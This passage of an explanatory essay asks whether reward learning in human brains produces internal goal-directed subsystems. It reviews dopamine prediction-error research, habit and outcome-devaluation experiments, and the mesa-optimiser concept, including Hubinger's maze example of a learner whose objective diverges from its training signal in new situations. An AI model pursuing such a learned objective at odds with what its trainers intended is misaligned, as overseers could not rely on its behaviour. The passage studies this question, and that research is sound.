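# Whether learning in human brains produces internal goal-directed subsystems

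## What would count as a goal-directed subsystem learned by a brain?

Human brains learn from reward. Food, warmth, relief from pain and other people's approval change what a person does next time, and over the years this learning builds many of an adult's skills, tastes and routines. Psychologists have studied the process in animals for more than a century, and neuroscientists now describe it in the brain using reinforcement learning, a mathematical theory from computer science. It is less settled whether this learning produces only habits and predictions that serve one shared system of values, or also parts that pursue goals of their own. Such a part would hold some outcome as its target and pick actions because they would bring that outcome about. In 2019, theorists of machine learning began to ask the same question about artificial neural networks, and some of them turned to the brain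 for evidence.

A person decides in the morning to leave their phone alone until lunch. At half past ten, a file is slow to load, and the person picks up the phone and unlocks it without thinking. Perhaps part of the brain had the goal of getting messages and used the phone to get them. Perhaps no goal was involved, and the pause triggered the same movement that hundreds of earlier pauses had triggered. Or perhaps the person's single system of values weighed the resolution against the chance of a message and favored the message too quickly for the person to notice.

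Alerts explain little of such checking. Heitmayer and Lahlou (2021), in *Why are smartphones disruptive?*, gave wearable cameras to 37 people and collected 200 hours of footage with 1,130 phone interactions. A London School of Economics news item, *We engage with our phones every five minutes new study shows* (2020), reports that users began 89% of the interactions and alerts prompted 11%. But an interaction that the user begins could still come from any of the three sources. Koban (2025), in *When Digital Connectivity Drivers Meet Digital Disconnection*, treats ordinary checking as a habit, which runs when a cue appears unless the person inhibits it and which can persist after the rewards that formed it are gone. Koban describes compulsive checking as an urge that the person cannot stop even when it does serious harm. In surveys of 1,922 young people in the United States and 2,107 in Indonesia,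 answers about the two kinds of checking correlated at roughly 0.66 to 0.68, which makes them closely related but still distinguishable. Such questionnaires record how checking feels but cannot show what made the person reach for the phone.

### Reward, value and two ways of choosing

In reinforcement learning, reward is the signal that drives learning. In a brain, largely innate circuits determine reward, so a sweet taste or warmth on a cold day produces it without prior learning. Reward is different from pleasure and from what a person wants. Value is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation, an action or a plan will bring in the long run, so a dull train journey can have high value if it ends at a friend's house. Value in this sense is different from a person's values, which are what the person cares about. A policy is the rule that links situations to actions, whether it is a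 simple table of responses or the result of long calculation.

A brain or a program can make model-free choices by comparing stored values or action tendencies without working out consequences. It can make model-based choices by using a learned model of the world to predict what each action would lead to. Suppose a person has resolved not to check their phone. Checking brings a welcome message one time in five, such a message is worth 10 units of reward, and breaking the resolution takes away 3 units. A model-based chooser calculates an expected reward of 2, subtracts 3, and leaves the phone alone. A model-free chooser reaches for the phone because its stored value for reaching during a pause, say 4, left over from the years before the resolution, is higher than its value for sitting still. If the network goes down, the model-based estimate falls as soon as the person hears about it, while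 the stored value falls only after a run of empty checks.

Drummond and Niv (2024) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that this resistance to change arises because a stored value is a total. It does not contain the separate outcomes and probabilities that went into it, so one of them cannot be corrected alone. In their example, a person who has moved house can plan a new route home from work, but may take the old turning to the old address while talking to a friend.

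These two descriptions are of algorithms, and the brain need not have a separate part for each. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, a 2020 review, warns against overconfidently mapping the two onto mental processes. Drummond and Niv add that the brain probably uses at least one other method, recalling a single past episode that went well and repeating it.

Five parts of the brain matter for what follows. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send brief signals that largely track reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward received and the reward the brain predicted. The striatum, deep in each hemisphere, receives these signals and input from the cortex, and helps select actions. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps people plan and keep aims in mind. The hippocampus supports memory for places and events, and planning circuits draw on it. The hypothalamus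 monitors bodily states such as hunger, thirst and temperature, and so affects how rewarding food, water or warmth is at a given moment.

### Evolution and learning within one life

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "base optimiser" for the outer process that shapes a learner according to some criterion. Two such processes shape a human brain, and discussions of learned goals often conflate them.

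Evolution selects genomes over generations, to a first approximation by reproductive success. Learning from reward changes the connections inside one brain from moment to moment, according to the reward signal, and those changes are lost when the person dies. The two processes are linked because evolution shaped the circuits that determine what a brain finds rewarding. Evolution is much slower, and Steven Byrnes points out in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* that it takes decades to find out how well a genotype does.

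The human example in Hubinger and colleagues' paper concerns evolution. Plants, they write, carry out rules of thumb that evolution selected, whereas humans also plan, and plan for things that evolution did not select for. People who decide not to have children do badly by evolution's criterion and may do well by their own. The authors offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Even at full strength it would establish only that evolution produced a planning animal. It leaves open whether reward, acting on that animal over a lifetime, goes on to produce further goal-seekers inside it, which is a separate question and the harder one. (Writers on AI also use evolution as an analogy for the training of neural networks, and that use raises difficulties of its own.)

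Byrnes argues that the brain fits two descriptions. Evolution searched over designs for the whole brain. Within a life, circuits that evolution built below the cortex send signals that steer a learning and planning system centred on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Byrnes calls such a planner a steered optimiser, meaning that its learning design is built in and signals from another system shape its goals in real time. For example, a person might try a new food, find it delicious, and from then on want it enough to plan a trip to a different shop. On this account, the reward installed the goal, but the machinery that pursues it was there from the start. Much of the disagreement about learned goals in brains is over whether a desire like this is a new subsystem or a new goal within an existing one.

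### Two definitions

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system explicitly represents. When a base optimiser produces a learned system of this kind, they call that system a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

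The definition might exclude people if applied strictly, because people often act without searching and their aims change with the setting. Byrnes therefore loosens it and counts anything as an optimiser if it at least sometimes uses foresight to pursue goals, even inconsistent ones.

The other definition comes from the study of animals that press levers for food. According to *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine hold that an action is goal-directed when it depends on both knowledge of what it causes and the current value of that outcome. The chapter *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion. A habit does not meet both criteria, because a situation triggers it and it persists when the person or animal no longer wants its outcome.

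The belief and the desire must also produce the action together. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes a 2016 wording that requires the two representations to interact so that they make sense of the action as a means to the goal. The person in the phone example likes messages and believes that the phone delivers them, but if the pause alone triggered the movement, neither state helped cause it.

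Not everyone thinks desire belongs in the definition. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, accepts experimental evidence that people internally represent the likely outcomes of their actions, but finds that the same experiments do not establish a separate role for desire. This objection has some force if desire means a feeling, but less if the definition requires only that something inside the agent mark one outcome as the one to bring about. Without that mark, a representation of an outcome could be just a forecast.

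The definitions overlap a good deal but differ in some cases. A hungry rat that presses its only lever because it expects food and wants it is acting for a goal by Dickinson and Balleine's standard. But it is doubtful that the rat is searching over options, unless choosing between pressing and not pressing counts as a search. The definitions also require different evidence. Applying Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires examining the algorithm, which nobody can yet read directly from a brain. Animal researchers have a working definition, which *Hierarchical Action Control* states as sensitivity to changes in what the action causes and in the value of the outcome. An experimenter can make both changes. The standard way to change the outcome's value is outcome devaluation, such as feeding a rat to fullness on the food that the lever delivers.

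### Four tests for a learned goal-seeker

Together, the definitions supply most of the tests a part of the brain would have to pass to count as a learned goal-directed subsystem. The tests can be called learning, target, prediction and separation.

A part passes the learning test only if reward learning produced it during the individual's own life. Byrnes's food example shows why the verdict has to specify whether reward learning produced the machinery that pursues the goal, the goal itself, or both. If the planner is built in and the taste for a food is learned, only the taste passes the test.

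To pass the target test, a part of the brain must represent an outcome to bring about, and that target must be its own. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* also treats internal representations of desired outcomes as necessary for goal-directed action. A stored model-free value fails the test because it attaches a number to an action without representing an outcome. Drummond and Niv describe model-based and model-free systems that can favor different actions, but these systems are two ways of estimating the same reward, so they don't amount to two targets. A target is a part's own only if it can diverge from the reward signal that trained the part and from whatever the rest of the brain is pursuing.

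Under the prediction test, the part must select actions because of what it predicts they will lead to. A circuit that predicts food perfectly but doesn't affect what the animal does would fail, and so would a habit, which selects actions without relying on predictions of their outcomes.

The separation test comes from the idea of a subsystem, not from either definition. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" for a whole network that carries out a search, and they warn that it does not mean a "subsystem" or "subagent" within one. To count as a subsystem, a part must be one that could, at least in principle, be silenced or given a different target while the rest of the brain keeps pursuing its own. There is evidence of such separation in rats. Drummond and Niv report that damage to one of two loops through the cortex and striatum leaves the other in control of behaviour. But separation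 is a matter of degree, because the loops are interconnected and the methods can share work. For example, a planner can look a few steps ahead and then use stored values to judge the positions it reaches, which is roughly how skilled chess players describe the middle of a game.

A candidate that meets the criteria for learning, target and prediction but not separation is best described as a goal that the person has acquired and pursues with their ordinary mental abilities. It is reasonable to speak of a second goal-seeker inside the person only if the candidate also meets the separation criterion.

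### A thermostat, a reflex, a chess program and a person

A household thermostat has a target in a limited sense, because turning the dial changes what the device brings about, and it is easy to separate from the house. But it has learned nothing and predicts nothing. It just turns the heating on when the reading falls below the setting. A more elaborate model that learned how long the rooms take to warm, and switched on early to reach 20 degrees by seven o'clock, would do better on prediction, but its target would still come from the owner. A set point is therefore weak evidence of a learned goal-directed subsystem, and a brain has many set points for temperature, salt and water that no one needs to regard as agents.

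A reflex is a weaker candidate, although it can look more purposeful, as when a hand jerks back from a hot pan before the skin burns. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* describes reflexes as an innate set of responses to a limited, predefined class of stimuli. The withdrawal circuit meets the separation criterion but not the others, because evolution selected the response and the circuit does not represent unburnt skin. Learning can extend a reflex without making it goal-directed. A dog learns to salivate at a bell that has often come before food, but this response still requires no target and no choice among consequences.

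The chess program is the clearest case of search. It has a definition of winning, a rule for scoring positions, and a routine that works through moves and replies to find the line with the best score. It clearly meets the criteria for target and prediction. Its aim is also separable from its search routine, because reversing the sign of the scores would make the same routine find losing lines. It falls short on learning. People wrote every part of older programs. Programs that train by self-play learn from experience how to score positions, but programmers usually still supply the search routine and the definition of winning. This is close to the arrangement Byrnes attributes to the brain.

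A whole person has targets and sometimes chooses by predicted consequences. A person only partly meets the learning criterion, since the genome laid out the brain and experience filled in much of what the person wants. A person fails the separation criterion, because the subsystem has to be a part of the person. "Humans are mesa-optimisers" may therefore be a fair description of what evolution produced, but it is no evidence that a human contains a mesa-optimiser.

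### Why purposeful behaviour does not settle the matter

Any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some objective. Hubinger and colleagues make this point with what they call a behavioural objective, the objective an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what a system does. Even a brick has one, because we can define an objective that scores 1 if the system does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Such a description is true but useless, because it doesn't predict what the system would do if circumstances changed.

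Even when a sensible goal fits the behaviour, different internal mechanisms could be producing it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave the example of a learner that trains on small mazes with a green arrow at each exit. It may learn to aim at the exit or at the arrow, or it may have no internal aim and rely on rules of thumb that happen to work. All three behave alike during training. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, a learner that aims at the arrow stops there, one that aims at the exit walks past it, and one that relies on rules of thumb may get lost. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a behavioural definition might be more practical, because training selects mainly on behaviour and the insides of networks are hard to read. Hubinger agreed about how training works, but replied that the cases of interest are new situations, where systems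 with identical records behave differently because of what is inside them.

Brains present the same difficulty, and experimenters also deal with it by changing the situation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* distinguishes actions that an animal performs with the goal in memory from habits that may lead to the same goal without the animal holding it in memory. The two can look identical as long as the situation stays the same.

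One test is to put the phone in a drawer in another room and wait for the next slow file. If the pause and the sight of the phone had been triggering a habit, the person may reach towards the empty place on the desk and then stop. If something in the person was pursuing messages, the person may find another way to get them, perhaps by signing in on a borrowed computer, using movements that earlier rewards had not linked to that pause. A stored response would not easily explain a new means to the same outcome, so this would be good evidence for a target and for prediction. It would be little evidence of separation, because the planning that led to the borrowed computer may be the same planning that gets the person to work in the morning, used for half a minute to satisfy a wish for messages.

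## How does the brain learn from reward?

On the standard account, a person comes to want messages because some past messages were better than the brain had predicted. Each surprise changed a learned estimate a little, and those estimates now influence what the person does. The usual mathematical description of these changes is temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. It divides experience into states, such as "the light has just come on", and gives each state a value. When an animal passes from one state to the next, the algorithm computes a reward prediction error:

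δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives during the step, V(now) is the value of the state the animal is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the state it is entering. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm adds a fraction of δ to V(now), so the estimate rises when things go better than expected and falls when they go worse.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment and gets juice worth 1 unit of reward. All values start at zero, the algorithm adds half of each error to the estimate, and γ is 1 for simplicity. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the period before it stays at zero. On the first trial, only the juice produces an error, 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from the light to the wait produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which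 raises the value of the light to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time, 0 + 0.25 − 0 = 0.25.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
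| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |

With enough practice, the prediction error occurs only when the light appears, and juice that arrives on schedule produces none. If the juice doesn't come, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The light's value would be the same if the monkey had been getting a grape worth 1 unit instead of juice.

### The dopamine evidence

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques behave much like δ. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a reward-predicting cue appeared. They fired less when an expected reward did not come, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a later task in which monkeys received several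 rewards in sequence, and the neurons' firing closely followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and the predicted sum.

Evidence from people is mostly less direct. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) concerns a brain wave that appears about a quarter to a third of a second after good news. As people learn, this response moves from the outcome to the cue, as expected from the table, but scalp electrodes cannot isolate dopamine neurons.

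Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this in rats using an effect called blocking. They first taught the rats that a sound meant sugar water, then presented the sound together with a light, followed by the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the reward and leaves no prediction error to drive learning.

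The researchers had given some rats a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, so that pulses through an optical fiber could make the neurons fire. When they triggered one second of firing as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the light. On the first test with the light alone, these rats spent more time at the reward port than rats without the protein or rats that had received the same pulses between trials. The difference faded over three test trials without sugar water. In another experiment, the team replaced the sugar water with plain water. Rats that got dopamine stimulation with the water kept going to the port, and a day later, without stimulation, they still reached it faster than the controls.

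Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether stimulation simply made sugar water more attractive, and found that it did not change the rats' preference between two flavors. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a burst of dopamine at the time of reward can cause learning about an earlier cue. They are weaker evidence about what the rat learns, since it might go to the port because of a stored value or because the light now reminds it of sugar water.

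### The actor and the critic

An actor-critic scheme separates learning values from selecting actions. The critic learns the value of each situation, and the actor learns how strongly to favor each action there. The same prediction error, δ, trains both. If a monkey presses the left lever and gets more juice than the critic predicted, δ is positive, so the critic raises its estimate for the situation and the actor becomes more likely to press left. If the monkey gets less juice than predicted, the estimate and the tendency to press left both decrease. The actor receives only a measure of how much better or worse things went than predicted, not information about the juice itself.

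A long-standing proposal places the critic in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and the actor in the dorsal striatum, which is more closely linked to movement. Dopamine neurons project to both regions, so they could deliver the error to each. The two roles are probably not divided so neatly. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) found that, in mice, neurons in a middle part of the dorsal striatum represented the values of actions more strongly than neurons in the nucleus accumbens did. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* suggests that the critic may lie largely in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes.

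The evidence is better for how the error itself arises. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports on mouse experiments in which Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard paired a smell with direct stimulation of dopamine fibers in place of a natural reward. Over time, a class of neurons in the striatum, D1 medium spiny neurons, came to respond to the smell. Stimulating these neurons produced a burst in the dopamine neurons and then, slightly later, inhibited them. Since the inhibition reflects the input from a moment before, the dopamine neurons in effect subtract the value at one moment from the value at the next, which is approximately γV(next) − V(now). *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell et al., 2025) describes this comparison of neighboring moments as the core of the algorithm.

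The circuit did the same in untrained mice. So the mechanism for computing errors seems to be innate, at least in this loop, and learning supplies the values. An actor and a critic trained this way would fail the target test, as other stored model-free values do. If reward learning did only this, it would produce only habits and predictions.

### Where reward comes from

The term r in the equation comes largely from innate circuits, including some in the brainstem and the hypothalamus. Nerves from the tongue carry taste signals to the brainstem, and rats still swallow sweet liquids and reject bitter ones after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from everything above it. In the hypothalamus, some neurons respond to hormones that reflect the body's fat stores, and others respond to the saltiness of the blood. Both regions send connections to dopamine neurons. Steven Byrnes calls this largely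 innate machinery the Steering Subsystem. How these circuits determine the amount of reward is still unclear, as the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa.

One theory derives the amount of reward from the body's needs. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines a primary reward as an outcome that meets a physiological need. The model represents the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity that the body regulates, such as water or glucose. Drive is the distance from that point to a set point, and reward is the reduction in drive. For example, if the set point for water is 100 and a thirsty rat is at 80, a drink that adds 10 reduces the distance from 20 to 10, so the reward is 10. If the rat is at 98, the same drink takes it to 108, which increases the distance from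 2 to 8, so the reward is −6.

Under this definition, undiscounted rewards along any route add up to the distance from the set point at the start minus the distance at the end. With discounting, slow or roundabout routes yield less reward. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises the discounted total of its departures from the set point, so seeking reward and keeping the body stable are in this sense the same objective.

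Experiments support the idea that need changes the dopamine signal. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, measured dopamine in rats choosing between food and a sugar solution. After the rats had eaten their fill of the food, dopamine release fell for the food and rose for the sugar solution. The old pattern returned once the rats were hungry again. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the homeostatic model to a similar effect in rats, whose dopamine response to the taste of salt depends on whether they are short of sodium.

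The model fits hunger and thirst more easily than praise or a good joke, for which nobody has found a set point. Even with food, the brain has to assign a reward before digestion, so it uses taste as a stand-in. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy. Innate circuits therefore don't always reward what the body needs, and a learned desire could match only one of the two.

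### One number or many

In the original theory, every dopamine neuron broadcasts the same number. Dudhabhate and Costa describe several findings that conflict with this. Dopamine neurons differ in their genetic profiles and in where they project, and many do not carry reward prediction errors. Some respond when the animal gets a different kind of reward than it expected, even if the two are similar in size. The theory fits best in the pathway from the midbrain to the ventral striatum, but even there the neurons differ from one another.

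*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the differences between neurons are useful. Suppose a cue leads to 0 or 10 drops of water with equal chance. A neuron that gives equal weight to good and bad surprises will settle on a prediction of 5. A neuron that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones will settle on 7.5, where the upward and downward pushes balance, and one with the opposite bias will settle on 2.5. Six drops would then be a bad surprise for the neuron predicting 7.5 and a good surprise for the other two. Together, the neurons can represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

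Recordings from dopamine neurons in mice fit the theory that the brain represents a distribution of possible rewards. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* lists the main findings: neurons differ in the reward size at which their response changes from negative to positive and in how they weigh good and bad surprises, and these two differences are correlated. The paper also offers another explanation for the unequal weighting, so the data do not show that this weighting evolved to represent distributions. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, so it is less likely to be unique to dopamine neurons.

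Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice on four smells that predicted water after delays of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The responses of the 50 dopamine neurons they recorded shrank with delay at different rates, and a neuron's rate in this task correlated with its rate in another task.

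A brain with several discount factors can recover information that a single one would lose. With a discount factor of 0.5 per second, 1 unit of reward after one second and 2 units after two seconds both have a value of 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, their values are 0.9 and 1.62, so a brain that uses both factors can distinguish the small early reward from the larger late one.

*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, which appeared in the same issue of Nature, combines the two ideas. Its supplement lists 43 identified neurons in six mice. In the thesis behind the paper, Sousa (2024) reports that 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue was enough to decode a map of the possible sizes and times of future rewards. The times on this map correlated with when the mice began to act in anticipation.

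The error may also depend on where in the brain the dopamine arrives. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that, in rats, dopamine reflects rewards over long periods in the ventral striatum and over much shorter periods in the dorsolateral striatum. In mice, *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* found that dorsolateral dopamine fits an error calculated from the visible stimulus alone, even when the animal has other grounds for expecting reward. A region trained on that signal would learn from an error that leaves out those other grounds.

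Whether different neurons carry errors about different kinds of reward matters more for the question of learned goals. *Reward Bases*, a 2024 model, keeps a separate value for each kind of reward and adds them up, weighting each by the animal's current need. Suppose a cue has a water value of 8 and the weight on water is 1. Once the animal has drunk enough, the weight might fall to 0.1, and the cue would immediately be worth 0.8 without any new learning. This could explain why dopamine responses in Papageorgiou and colleagues' rats changed so quickly. It also complicates outcome devaluation as a test for goals, because an animal using only these stored values would still stop working for water when sated. However, the direct evidence is limited and comes mainly from a reanalysis of a small set of recordings from one monkey, in which some neurons carried errors for one type of reward more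 than for the other.

### The dispute over what dopamine signals

All these proposals keep the idea of an error in predicted reward. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues put forward a rival in which dopamine helps animals learn what causes rewards. Their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), works backward. When a meaningful event such as a reward occurs, the model updates its estimate of how often a given cue comes before it. Bayes' rule then turns this into a forecast:

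p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

If a tone precedes every reward, and an hour contains 20 tones and 10 rewards, the forecast is 1 × 10/20, or one reward for every two tones.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the backward-looking account in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that a smell meant water three times out of four. Then they gave one group extra water without warning, and another group the same extra water after a different smell. In both groups, half of all rewards now followed the original smell, so a backward-looking measure gives the same result for each. But only the mice given unannounced water licked less at the original smell, and their dopamine response to it fell much further than the other group's.

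Temporal-difference learning can explain this. Unannounced water makes the wait between trials more valuable, which reduces the jump in value when the smell arrives. But this explanation depends on how the model represents the wait. A version with no states for the wait wrongly predicted no change in either group, and a version with perfect timing predicted a fall in both. If researchers can choose the states after seeing the results, the theory is somewhat harder to refute. Qian and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that neural networks trained on temporal-difference errors develop a suitable representation without anyone designing it.

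The rival account, ANCCR, did better in an experiment reported in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). Mice learned that a short tone meant sugar water, with either about one minute or about ten minutes between trials. The mice with one-minute gaps needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, while those with ten-minute gaps needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively. The mice with longer gaps thus learned the same thing from about a tenth as many trials, in about the same total time. ANCCR predicts this because it updates at each reward and averages over a fixed stretch of past time, so each reward must count for more when rewards are rarer.

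Burke and colleagues also withheld half the rewards, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. The mice then needed about half as many rewards to learn. Standard temporal-difference models did not reproduce these results, and a version with the learning rate adjusted by hand still predicted dopamine incorrectly. The rule also has limits. With an hour between rewards, it predicted that the mice would learn in 1.3 trials, but they needed 3.6.

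The dispute is unresolved. The circuit from Uchida's laboratory is strong evidence that some dopamine neurons compute something close to a temporal-difference error. But Vijay Namboodiri, who developed ANCCR, told Mesa that the result does not "totally rule out" his model, which also involves a difference between present and previous value. Uchida does not think that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors, or even on dopamine.

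A further result from rats suggests that both accounts may be too narrow. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which, with and without rewards. The cues did not acquire value. The rats instead associated them with the events that came next, including events that had no value. If dopamine can teach an animal what leads to what, then it helps build the kind of world model that planning needs, and the step from reward learning to goal-directed action is shorter than the actor-critic scheme implies. (Dopamine also reaches the prefrontal cortex, where it may train networks that go on to learn by themselves.)

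### Is there one objective to be misaligned with?

Hubinger and colleagues call a learned objective misaligned if it differs from the objective of the process that produced it. For learning within a lifetime, the obvious candidate for this base objective is total future reward. A brain could have many dopamine channels and still have that one objective. Optimistic and pessimistic neurons make different predictions about the same water reward, and in Masset and colleagues' model, the values at different timescales affect behaviour only through a separate network that takes them as input.

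Parts of the brain could favor different choices if each acted on its own signal. Suppose one region learns with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8 per second and another with 0.95, and the animal can have 1 unit of reward now or 3 units in ten seconds. The later reward is worth about 0.3 to the first region and 1.8 to the second, so the first favors taking 1 unit now and the second favors waiting, even though each has learned its own signal perfectly. Separate prediction errors for food, water and company would have a similar effect, since there would be no fixed rate for exchanging one for another. Errors in predicting which event follows which, by contrast, do not favor any outcome.

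It is uncertain whether brains work this way. The evidence for gradients in time horizon across the rat striatum is stronger than the evidence for separate errors for separate rewards, and Keramati and Gutkin's model shows how the brain could combine many needs into one number before the signal reaches a dopamine neuron. But even that number changes with the state of the body. Someone who learns to look for messages during a lonely winter may still want them in a summer full of friends, when each message brings much less reward. The desire then matches the reward that formed it but not the reward the brain would assign now, and the theory of reward learning doesn't settle which of the two the desire should be judged against.

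## Do habits pursue goals?

A person who keeps reaching for their phone may still want messages, or may be reaching out of habit after they have stopped wanting them. Outcome devaluation experiments distinguish these possibilities in rats. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers food, and counts how often the rat presses it.

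Adams and Dickinson (1981) first reported the effect in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one food and also received another that did not depend on pressing. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the controls an aversion to the other food. Later checks confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. In the test without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

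A stored model-free value for pressing could not explain this, because no press had yet brought the rats anything unpleasant. The rats had learned separately that pressing brought this food and that the food was now unpleasant, and they had to combine the two. A general loss of interest in food would not explain the result either, because that should have affected both groups.

Continued pressing is harder to interpret. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught thirsty rats to earn sugar solution by performing two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes illness, either immediately after the rats had the sugar or six hours later. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second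 action less than the others did, but performed the first just as much. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less. So an animal may keep working for an outcome because it has not yet found out that it dislikes that outcome, and an experimenter who skips the second tasting could mistake a goal-directed action for a habit.

### Longer training and two regions of the striatum

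In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that the effect depends on how much training the rat has had. *Investigating habits*, a 2014 review, explains that rats with little training beyond the point of learning pressed less after the food became aversive, while rats with extensive training kept pressing. On the usual interpretation, pressing begins as a goal-directed action and with repetition becomes a response that the sight of the lever or cage can trigger.

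Later experiments complicated this pattern. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training and found that only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation. Overtraining can hardly explain insensitivity after two days. The reward schedule also matters. Under an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns little extra. Under a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control in rats on ratio schedules seemed to grow with training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation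 on average after at least 100 sessions, although some individuals became less so.

The evidence from brain damage is more consistent. The dorsal striatum has a medial part, which receives input from frontal areas of the cortex, and a lateral part, which receives input from areas for touch and movement. *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* (2005) describes rats that learned to press two levers for different outcomes. Damage to the rear of the medial part before training abolished their sensitivity to devaluation and to changes in whether pressing caused the outcome.

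Damage to the lateral part has the opposite effect. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats on interval schedules, which normally produce habits, and found that rats with lateral damage remained sensitive to devaluation. According to *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, a 2019 review, such rats stay goal-directed even after extended training. An animal with a habit therefore still has knowledge of outcomes elsewhere in its brain, and that knowledge can guide its behavior.

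The division is not absolute. *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* (Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from neurons in both parts of the rat striatum. The results suggest that the two regions contribute differently early on but work more alike once an action is well practised.

### Habits in people

For years the evidence that overtraining produces habits in people came from one experiment. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty trained 31 people to press keys for M&Ms or corn chips when particular patterns appeared on a screen. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and pressed the keys again with no snacks on offer. People in the three-day group adjusted their key pressing less than those in the one-day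 group, and brain scans showed that activity in the posterior putamen, a region linked to habits, had increased with practice.

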